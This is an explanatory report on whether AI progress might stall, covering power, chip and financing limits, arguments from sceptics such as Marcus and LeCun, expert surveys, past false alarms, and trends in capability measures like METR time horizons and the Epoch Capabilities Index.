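Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, on 16,000 H100 chips, which required 27 megawatts of power. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much computation. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, with a less precise number format doubling efficiency again, and expected runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power required by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts (GW). All US data centres together used about 20 GW in 2024, most of it for purposes other than AI.

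The largest AI data centres now need about 1 GW of power. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, has a capacity of about 1.1 GW. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continued, a 6 GW site would be possible around late 2028. The 2024 study estimated that 5 GW would be feasible by 2030, so construction is in line with that estimate or slightly ahead of it.

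Epoch AI found that computing capacity at the largest site has grown even faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024. The two rates imply that computing power per watt at the record sites has risen by roughly 40% a year. The 2024 study had assumed that chip efficiency would improve by 28% a year, before any gain from simpler number formats.

Companies can take a data centre from empty land to operation in under two years, but expanding the grid takes longer. New transmission lines typically take about ten years, and a new power plant in the United States waits an average of five years for its grid connection. Electrical transformers can take up to two years to arrive. A company that orders power in 2027 may therefore not receive it before 2030, whatever it pays.

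Gas and solar plants take less than two years to build, and a developer can put them next to its data centre to avoid some of the wait. Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 supplying power would cost about 40% as much as the chips, so developers could afford it. From 2000 to 2010, the United States added an average of 25 GW of gas capacity a year, but pipeline constraints, climate commitments and local opposition could prevent it from building that fast again.

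A developer can also split a training run between several sites, so no single grid has to supply all the power. Each site processes part of every batch, and the sites then combine their results. Epoch AI calculated that data centres on an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre could process 240 million batches this way in 300 days, enough for a run of about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, provided the connections could carry enough data. The main constraint would then be one company's share of the national power supply. The study's central estimate was 30 GW for all US AI data centres by 2030, of which the largest developer could use about 8 GW for a single run.

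### Money

Epoch AI estimates that the chips and buildings for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI.

Large technology companies provide much of the construction money. Their capital expenditure, or spending on lasting assets such as buildings and chips, is growing faster than their income. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that in the third quarter the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow, the cash their ordinary business brings in. Companies whose capital expenditure exceeds their operating cash flow have to borrow, sell shares or use their savings.

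AI data centres, hardware and networking already accounted for 1.4% of US economic output in the first quarter of 2026, twice the earlier share. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts worldwide capital expenditure on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. Four more years of growth at the past decade's rate, 2.5-fold a year, would bring it to $39 trillion, almost two-thirds of the roughly $60 trillion that the world's workers earn in a year. Spending growth will almost certainly have to slow before then, unless AI makes the economy grow far faster than it ever has. Cunningham and colleagues describe this limit as running out of GDP.

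Whether money is already the main constraint is disputed. The Information describes capital as the primary bottleneck, citing an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that one gigawatt of capacity can cost up to $50 billion. But the article introduces a panel of executives from three companies that rent out AI chips and need capital to buy them. The consultancy McKinsey projects that demand could reach 156 GW by 2030, for a total of about $7 trillion. The New Carlisle site cost about $35 billion, or $32 billion per gigawatt. At that price, 156 GW would cost about $5 trillion.

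However, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from a study of Anthropic's construction plans that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, even though the largest developers' plans cost far more than their profits. But Anthropic is one of the most successful AI companies, and others may find it harder to raise money.

More investment depends on revenue, or on investors' belief that it will come. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI developers still fund most of their spending with outside investment, and that their revenue has typically grown about threefold a year. If a developer's compute bill grows fourfold a year and its revenue threefold, the gap widens every year. New customers help less than at an ordinary software company. An expert interviewed in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* says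 that ten times as much use costs the provider roughly ten times as much, while a subscriber on a flat rate pays the same.

Developers also must order much of their capacity before they know how many customers they will have. Axios points out that buying too much hurts profits and buying too little drives customers to competitors. A few disappointing years could therefore turn investors away even if physical resources were still available and more compute still brought better models.

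### How much would slower compute growth delay AI?

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) calculates how slower growth in compute would affect AI capabilities. It measures capability by time horizon, the time a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that the time horizon for software tasks at a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

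The model consists of two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

- Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. The first equation makes the horizon depend only on effective compute, A × C.
- E is experimental compute, which researchers use to test new methods. The second equation gives the speed at which algorithms improve.
- λ sets how much additional experiments speed up this improvement, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms get better.

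If experimental compute grows steadily, the second equation settles into a state in which the growth rate of A is λ/β times the growth rate of E. Better algorithms thus come from compute as well. The team then assumes that training and experimental compute both grow at the same rate as a developer's total compute for research and development. This gives:

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

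Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. From 2019 to 2025 both the horizon and compute grew at steady rates, so γ must have been roughly constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon, which then doubles every fourteen months instead of every seven.

To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family are trained in nearly the same way, so the differences between them come mainly from compute. Over about four orders of magnitude of compute, a single slope explained 91% of the variation in horizons within each combination of model family and test, and 95% after an adjustment for models too small or too large for their training data.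 The evidence is limited, because the team inferred most of the horizons from other benchmark scores, and the gains levelled off slightly among the largest models.

For the forecast, the team used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. In those projections, compute grows at close to its earlier rate until about 2028, then more slowly. The team assumed that after 2030 growth would continue at the 2029–2030 rate and that chips would keep getting cheaper as before.

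The model projects a two-year delay for a one-week horizon at 50% reliability. A one-month horizon arrives in 2033 instead of 2029 at 50% reliability, and seven years late at 80%. Harder milestones are delayed more because a larger part of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. If growth halved at the start of 2028, a milestone one year away on the old trend would take two years, and one four years away would take eight.

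If the levelling off among the largest models is real, the delays are longer. In a version of the model where γ falls as compute grows, the delay to the one-week horizon is seven years instead of two.

The most important assumption is that compute, rather than research labour, limits algorithmic progress. This assumption rules out what the paper calls a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software ever faster without more hardware. If AI researchers could find better methods with few experiments, slower compute growth would matter much less. Adding human labour to the model changes the result only slightly. With staff numbers growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But this calculation does not include a sudden increase in AI labour.

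The past trend may also be a poor guide. If horizons grew faster after 2025 without a matching rise in compute growth, the ratio from 2018–2025 would be too low and the predicted delays too long. The data also cannot precisely separate the contributions of compute and algorithms. The model implies that algorithmic efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year, but the confidence interval is about 2 to 37.

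Finally, the forecast relies on the spending plan of one company, OpenAI, which could raise more money than it expected or be overtaken by a competitor. The forecast assumes a slowdown starting around 2028, so spending figures from 2026 cannot show whether it is right.

### Which shortage is likely to come first?

Chips are the most likely to run short first, and to some extent they already have, since developers are turning away business they would like to accept. Epoch AI's 2024 study found electricity to be a tighter limit than chips, but the largest data centers have kept growing, and developers can build their own power plants or link several locations. Electricity could still become the tighter limit in regions where the grid has no spare capacity. The chip shortage limits the pace of growth, but supply still multiplies by about 2.5 each year.

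A shortage of money is the most likely cause of a longer slowdown, probably starting around 2028, because spending can't keep growing at its recent rate without a very large increase in revenue. A fall in investor confidence could bring the slowdown forward, and unusually profitable AI could delay it.

Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that bottlenecks in data or energy could slow progress or bring it to a plateau before 2030, and equally plausible that progress continues at its recent pace or accelerates dramatically. A plateau would take a much more severe shortage than a slowdown would. If spending on chips stopped growing, falling hardware prices would still let developers buy about 1.5 times as much compute each year as the year before. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, if annual growth in compute fell from fourfold to 1.5-fold, a seven-month doubling time would lengthen to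 about two years.

Under the model's second equation, algorithms would still improve if compute stopped growing, but by a smaller percentage each year. The result could eventually look much like a technical wall. None of the four inputs seems likely to stop compute growth before 2030, though a marked slowdown is much more likely.

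## Why do some researchers expect current methods to stall?

If current methods have a limit, as several well-known researchers argue, developers could fail to build better models even with all the data, chips, electricity and money they wanted. Most of these researchers, however, make a narrower claim than a technical wall. They believe that scaling alone, meaning training ever larger language models on more data with more compute, will not produce human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI).

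Someone can expect current methods to stall and still expect fast progress from other methods. Yann LeCun, who was chief AI scientist at Meta until 2025, said before he left that developers would not reach human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). He then founded a company, AMI Labs, to develop an alternative, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. Investors in AMI Labs are betting that AI will keep advancing by a different route, so LeCun's position is weak support for the view that it will stop.

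### Marcus on reliability

The psychologist Gary Marcus made the best-known case against scaling in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022). All current frontier models use deep learning, which is the training of neural networks with many layers. Marcus argues that these networks recognise patterns, so they do well on cases that resemble their training examples and badly on "outliers" that don't. In one of his examples, a Tesla in self-driving mode failed to recognise a person holding up a stop sign in the middle of a road. In another, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a story about someone who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, and GPT-3 continued it by having the person drink the mixture and die.

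Marcus also doubts that the scaling laws measure the right thing, because they describe how well a model predicts words, which he does not equate with understanding. He adds that the laws are only observed patterns and might stop holding, much as Moore's law, a long-running trend in chip production, arguably began to slow.

As a remedy, he proposes combining neural networks with symbol manipulation, in which a program applies explicit rules to symbols. For example, the rule x = y + 2 works for every value of y, including values that are not in the training examples. As evidence, he cites the 2021 NetHack Challenge, a contest in a video game that generates a new dungeon for every round. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entries by a score of 3 to 1.

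Training on a wider range of data can make former outliers familiar to a model, and newer models avoid many of the mistakes Marcus listed. His diagnosis still fits some of their failures. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress* (2026) reports that AI can now win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet a top model reads analogue clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time.

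In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam finds a similar gap in ordinary work, using data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models completed with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than forecasts based on benchmarks had implied. This supports Marcus on reliability, but it doesn't show a stall, because the tasks were still getting longer.

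Developers have also adopted part of Marcus's remedy: current models can write and run ordinary computer programs, which is a form of symbol manipulation. If that makes them more reliable, Marcus was right about hybrids, and his argument points to a way past the limit. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he compares language models to fast, reflexive thinking and classical AI to deliberate reasoning, and expects a combination of the two to get "part of the way there". His argument would support a technical wall only if nobody could make the combination work.

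### LeCun on world models

LeCun objects to what language models predict and to what they learn from. A language model predicts the next token, whereas LeCun's design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), compresses what it observes into a summary and predicts how the summary will change. Given a video of a car at a junction, it would try to predict which way the car turns and ignore the leaves moving on the trees behind it.

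A world model is a system that can predict how the world changes and what its own actions would do. A machine with one could simulate an action before taking it, and so would need less trial and error. Transformer describes a robot that used V-JEPA 2, a world model from Meta, to move objects on command although it had never seen them before.

The main evidence for LeCun's view is that people need much less experience than machines do to learn a skill. The Transformer journalist had to log 50 supervised hours to qualify for a Florida driving licence, which is 1,500 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. The driving system of Waymo, a company that runs driverless taxis, has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. But Waymo's system is not a language model, so the comparison reveals a weakness of machine learning in general. The comparison also leaves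 out the years a teenager spends watching objects move before starting driving lessons.

LeCun has also argued that a language model's errors accumulate because it builds each answer on the tokens it has already written. Small error rates would then compound into near-certain failure, as in the 20-step task, but only if the model could never recover from a mistake. Reasoning models often recover by noticing an error and redoing the step, and they solve problems that take many thousands of tokens.

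The strongest reply to LeCun is that predicting text well has already required language models to form complex internal representations, and nobody has shown a limit to this. Transformer finds "little hard evidence" that scaling will stop working soon. World models can currently plan only fairly short and specific tasks, so language models might reach human level before the alternatives mature. If world models turn out to be better, the largest companies can switch to them. In early 2025, Google DeepMind announced plans for large models that simulate the world.

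### Sutskever and Hooker on size

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and helped build AlexNet, which showed the value of large neural networks in 2012. In November 2025 he divided the field's recent history into an "age of research" from 2012 to 2020 and an "age of scaling" from 2020 to 2025. He said models are now so large that "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He granted that a further hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but doubted that it would transform AI.

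A year earlier he had told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued, and that "scaling the right thing" mattered more than ever. He evidently expects developers to find something better to scale. He published no measurements with either statement, so outsiders cannot tell whether he had seen models fall short of the scaling curve or only the shrinking gains that the curve predicts. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has much less money than its competitors and would benefit if ideas came to matter more than size. The heads of the largest developers, who insist that scaling still works, have the opposite interest.

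Sara Hooker, who used to lead research at the AI company Cohere, argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and performance is uncertain and keeps changing, because better data and training techniques can make up for smaller size. She points to small models that outperform much larger ones, such as Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, which beats the older Falcon 180B, with 180 billion.

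Falcon has about 22 times as many parameters as the small Llama 3 model, but the difference in training compute is smaller. Meta trained Llama on 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used only 3.5 trillion. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so Falcon took about 5 times as much compute. Llama's remaining advantage came from better methods and data, which also improve large models. Meta released a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on the same day, and it outperformed the small one.

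Hooker's comparison therefore shows that compute alone is a poor guide to ability when models date from different years, but not that extra compute has stopped helping. It is even evidence against a technical wall, because progress from better methods could continue after the gains from larger models shrink.

### Is there a mathematical limit?

In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) claim to prove that language models cannot do tasks above a certain complexity. They start from the amount of arithmetic a transformer performs. The network compares every token with every other, so processing N tokens, each represented by a list of d numbers, takes roughly N² × d operations, however difficult the question is. A small Llama model performed 109,243,372,873 operations on every 17-token prompt they gave it.

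From there the argument runs as follows:

1. Some tasks need more than N² × d operations. The time-hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, guarantees that such tasks exist.
2. Nothing can complete a task correctly in fewer operations than the task requires.
3. A language model that receives such a task will therefore answer wrongly, or be right only by accident.

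Sikka and Sikka extend this argument to checking answers. Suppose one AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) claims to have found the shortest route through 20 cities. If a second agent checked the claim by comparing that route with every other, it would have to examine about 10¹⁷ routes, far more than the bound allows. They conclude that one agent generally cannot verify another's work on tasks this complex.

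One problem is that the bound covers a single pass through the network, which produces one token. A model that reasons before answering makes a new pass for each token it writes, and each pass can use the results of the earlier ones. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024) that an idealised transformer, if it may write enough intermediate tokens, can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Their proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

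Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning helps, for two reasons. Each pass is still subject to the same bound, and models can write far fewer tokens than many tasks would need. The first reason is weaker than the second, because many small steps can add up to a large calculation, as they do in any computer. For the second, they cite researchers at Apple who found that reasoning models fail on large versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs one at a time. A stack of 10 discs takes 1,023 moves and a stack of 20 takes more than a million, too many for a model to write out. But a model with access to a computer can write a few lines of code that make all the moves.

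Tools also solve the route problem. The 1962 Held–Karp algorithm finds the shortest route through 20 cities in roughly 400 million steps, which an ordinary laptop can do in seconds. Sikka and Sikka rule out shortcuts in their example, but a real agent can use them.

Some of their other examples fail even by their own reasoning. They say that a language model cannot multiply large matrices (tables of numbers), because multiplying two n-by-n tables takes about n³ multiplications. But a prompt that contains both tables has at least 2n² tokens, so N² is at least 4n⁴, which is more than n³. For 100-by-100 tables, the task takes about a million multiplications, whereas N² is at least 400 million. The model may still get the answer wrong, but not because it has too few operations. They also say that a model cannot work out how many strings of length k can be made from n tokens, but the answer is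 n to the power of k, which can be calculated without listing the strings.

Sikka and Sikka accept that several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities", and they mention systems that combine a language model with more rigorous software. Their limit applies to a single model working without help, and developers no longer build agents that way. The limit also applied to GPT-2 in 2019 just as much as it does to current models, and progress between them was rapid, so it gives forecasters no reason to expect a stall in any particular year.

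### What do panels and surveys of researchers say?

In November 2026, an expert panel convened by the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) concluded that scaling was reaching its limits. AI100, a Stanford project, convenes a new panel every five years. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired the 2026 panel of 12, according to *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026). Its members included Hooker, the Australian researcher Toby Walsh and Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard textbook on AI.

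The panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years. It now sees a shortage of new, high-quality data and considers the compute for frontier models too expensive. It expects developers to rely more on smarter algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning. Constantin also quotes the panel's view that AI "is not yet paying its way". This matters because a developer needs investors or customers to pay for the next model.

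Data and the cost of compute are inputs, so the panel is describing resources that are starting to limit progress, rather than failing returns. Longer reasoning also takes compute, so the panel is partly predicting a change in how developers use it.

The panel does not forecast a stall either. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists the panel's 12 main conclusions, the last of which is that the next five years should surprise people as much as the past five did if the current pace continues. According to Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), Wooldridge was due to give a talk on the findings and ask why the field's insiders had underestimated how far scaling would go. That underestimate is a reason to be cautious about the new panel's judgement of scaling too.

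Sceptics often cite a larger survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. It published the results in March 2025, in the report of its Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research. The survey had 475 respondents, most of them academics. About 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

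As the question was worded, both someone who expected a new algorithm to produce AGI by 2030 and someone who expected progress to end the next day should have answered "unlikely". The question also didn't specify what counts as a current approach. Reasoning models were still new, so respondents could reasonably have disagreed about whether to include reinforcement learning and long reasoning. The 76% is good evidence that most of those researchers doubted that scaling alone would be enough, but it is very weak evidence of how many expected a wall.

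Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton for their work on deep learning, told The Guardian that he sees "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall", in the form of an unforeseen difficulty that nobody solves quickly. Landymore quotes these comments in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*. Bengio warned that hitting a wall could cause a financial crash, because many investors expect advances to continue at the current pace. But he called a stall a "minority scenario" and thought continued progress more likely.

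Bengio gave no probability, and "minority" could mean 5% or 40%. His description is still more useful to a forecaster than the AAAI result, because the scenario he describes requires both an obstacle and a failure to find a way around it. Marcus, LeCun and Sutskever argue mainly that there is an obstacle, and each also has a way around it in mind.

### How have past predictions of a stall turned out?

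#### March 2022: "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

In the Nautilus essay, Marcus wrote that deep learning was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". He cited research on models larger than GPT-3, in which scaling had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. A larger model that clearly did better on those measures would have refuted his claim.

OpenAI released GPT-4 a year later. It scored 86.4% on the MMLU exam, compared with Chinchilla's 67.5%. OpenAI also reported that the model was more accurate than its predecessor on questions designed to elicit falsehoods. A reader of Marcus's newsletter cited GPT-4 as an objection to the essay's title. Marcus has since told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI.

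The essay's forecast of a stall was wrong, although Marcus hedged it with words such as "perhaps". Its claim that scaling alone will not lead to AGI remains undecided and is hard to test, because no one is trying scaling alone any more. Developers have added reinforcement learning, tools and longer reasoning to their models, and a sceptic can credit each success to these additions.

#### November 2024: OpenAI's Orion

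The Information reported in November 2024 that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, was a much smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3, and that it might be no better at some tasks, such as coding. Bloomberg reported similar trouble at Google and Anthropic. Commentators drew forecasts from these reports about existing models. Sparks (2024), in *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, wrote that the era of exponential growth might be ending and warned of a "Third AI Winter" unless the industry made fundamental changes to neural networks.

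The forecasts of a slowdown and a winter were both wrong, because clearly better models appeared within a year or so and investment continued. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and withdrew it from its service for software developers within months. By then it had already announced o3, a reasoning model that was much stronger at mathematics and code. According to The Decoder, the best score on one coding benchmark rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year, although OpenAI later found that some of the benchmark's problems had been in models' training data. Private investment in American AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025.

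The reports about Orion were probably accurate, but it was a mistake to treat pretraining as the whole of AI development. The reasoning model o1 was already on sale when Sparks wrote, and it kept the same basic network design, so he would have to stretch the meaning of "fundamental" to argue that reasoning models were the change he had asked for.

#### August 2025: GPT-5

GPT-5 disappointed many users. Landymore says that it scored marginally better than its predecessor on benchmarks, that users complained it was worse to talk to, and that the launch revived fears of a wall. This reaction implied that the next models would also bring little improvement. A clearly better model from any developer would have refuted that forecast.

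Google released Gemini 3 that November, which restored some confidence in the industry and shifted the doubts to OpenAI. A year later, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast on certain tests as the year before, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026). Naam's data on real work suggest that such tests overstate the practical gains, but he also describes models that keep improving.

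GPT-5 was also a weak test of scaling. OpenAI had released o3 only four months before, so even fast progress would have produced only a modest improvement over it. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, so its small gains are not evidence of what happens when a developer adds more compute.

All three alarms were based on one method or one company's model, and progress soon resumed through other methods or at other companies. A new alarm of the same kind deserves little weight by itself. An alarm would deserve more weight if several developers reported poor returns from pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning at the same time.

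## Has measured progress slowed?

Measured progress has not slowed since 2024, and by several measures it has sped up. But most of these measures use tasks that a program can grade, and the data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI are much less impressive.

Researchers have no natural unit of capability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a benchmark can rank two models but cannot show how much better one is. Suppose a score rises from 50% to 75% and then to 87.5%. The second gain is half the first in percentage points, but each gain halves the number of errors. Whether progress has slowed can therefore depend on how it is measured.

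### How a test goes flat while models improve

A benchmark separates models only while they get some of it right and some of it wrong, as Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* explains. A bad model and a terrible one both score 0%, and a good model and an excellent one both score 100%. Epoch AI describes the relationship with an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

- C is the model's capability.
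- D is the benchmark's difficulty, which is the capability at which a model scores 50%.
- α sets how sharply the score rises around that point.

The table applies the formula to two invented tests, both with α = 0.2. The old test has a difficulty of 150 and the new one 180.

| Capability | Score on the old test | Score on the new test |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 12% | 0.03% |
| 150 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 160 | 88% | 2% |
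| 170 | 98% | 12% |
| 180 | 99.8% | 50% |
| 190 | 99.97% | 88% |

Capability rises by the same amount in every row, but someone who had only the old test would think that progress ended at around 170. By then the old test is a saturated benchmark, meaning that the best models score so near the maximum that it can no longer show progress. On the new test, the same models seem to start improving rapidly just as their scores on the old test level off.

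The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, was about 5% in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 97.6% on a set of 43 problems and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, so scores on it will stay flat however good the next models are. The two scores come from slightly different sets of problems because Epoch AI had corrected errors in the benchmark, but those corrections could not explain a rise of more than 90 points.

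ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small game-like worlds without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them, but the best models at first solved almost none. A model's score depends heavily on the harness, the software that passes it each observation and manages what it remembers. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer, and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory features that OpenAI designed. Both results date from the same day, so the difference is not progress over time.

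After scores on older benchmarks level off, new benchmarks show steep gains again, partly because researchers choose tasks that current models fail. Developers may then train for the tests that attract attention. A steep rise on a new benchmark is good evidence that models can still learn what it tests, but weak evidence that AI as a whole is speeding up.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) tracks progress for longer than a single benchmark can. Epoch AI fits the S-shaped curve to many benchmarks together, using models tested on both older and newer benchmarks to link them. This puts every model's capability score on a single scale. The size of a point on that scale is a convention, but the trend in scores is informative.

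GPT-5 scored 150 on the index in August 2025. Thirteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. That is a rise of about 15 points a year, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 14 a year since late 2024. OpenAI's own version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

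The steady rate of progress since late 2024 is also faster than the rate before it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports a clear acceleration on several measures around when reasoning models arrived in 2024.

The index has the same limits as its tests, and Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to verify, where reinforcement learning works less well. A single number also hides uneven progress. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics benchmarks but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 at 167.

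### METR's time horizons

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR gives it tasks in software engineering and AI research, and measures or estimates how long a skilled person needs for each. It then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The model may finish such a task in minutes.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
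|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

The first four rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and the last from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR's March correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, which hardly affects a twelvefold rise in a year.

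In May 2026 METR called readings above 16 hours unreliable. Only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those and estimated the rest. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, and the suite had few that the best models failed. The interval for Opus 4.6 spans almost 15 months of progress at a doubling time of four months. Cotra, who works at METR, writes that she doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. If progress had stopped somewhere above that level, the chart could not have shown it.

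The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR replaced its earlier suite of 170 tasks in January, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89, mainly because the tasks had changed.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. It includes much longer tasks, so METR can again measure the best models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

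A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth in a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, estimated the same rate and predicted that it would fall in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of compute. The November trend shows no such fall yet, but the prediction also covers 2027. Forecasters have more often underestimated progress. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and she gave a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. Astra's time horizon of a working week is already near 40 hours, although METR measured it on a different task suite.

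The models did worse on the parts of the update that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. These results show that models are weak at such work today, but it would take results from several generations of models to tell whether they are improving at it more slowly.

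### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

Naam bases the case against the benchmarks on work that the companies' own staff gave to AI. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, benchmark-based estimates of task length are 33 times what OpenAI observes and 41 times what Google observes. Naam's ratios for the original AI 2027 scenario, a well-known forecast of very rapid progress, are 111 and 114.

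He estimates the time horizons he uses for comparison from models' ECI scores; METR did not measure them. The factors of 33 and 41 compare the same models in the benchmarks and in the workplace. For the best model available on 1 September, his method gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply that the 80% horizon in real work is about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The choice of model changes the ratio about fourfold.

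We can check the OpenAI figure roughly against OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which reports how often agents completed research tasks on their own. Suppose that a typical task is 2.8 hours long in the shorter group and 5.7 hours in the longer one. An S-shaped curve through the two success rates then gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
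| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 16 minutes are close to Naam's 12, so his figure is consistent with what OpenAI published. The calculation also supports his claim that the 80% horizon has grown slowly. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, a doubling time of five months, which is slower than METR's 3.6 months but still fast. The 80% row is less certain than the 50% row because it extends the curve to tasks far shorter than any in the data.

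A low 80% horizon can also have causes other than weak models. One objection Naam lists is that some tasks may be impossible. If 15% of the tasks staff hand over are impossible for anyone, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If 20% are impossible, it has to complete all the others. METR checks its tasks for confusing descriptions and scoring errors, whereas a company's log includes whatever people asked for.

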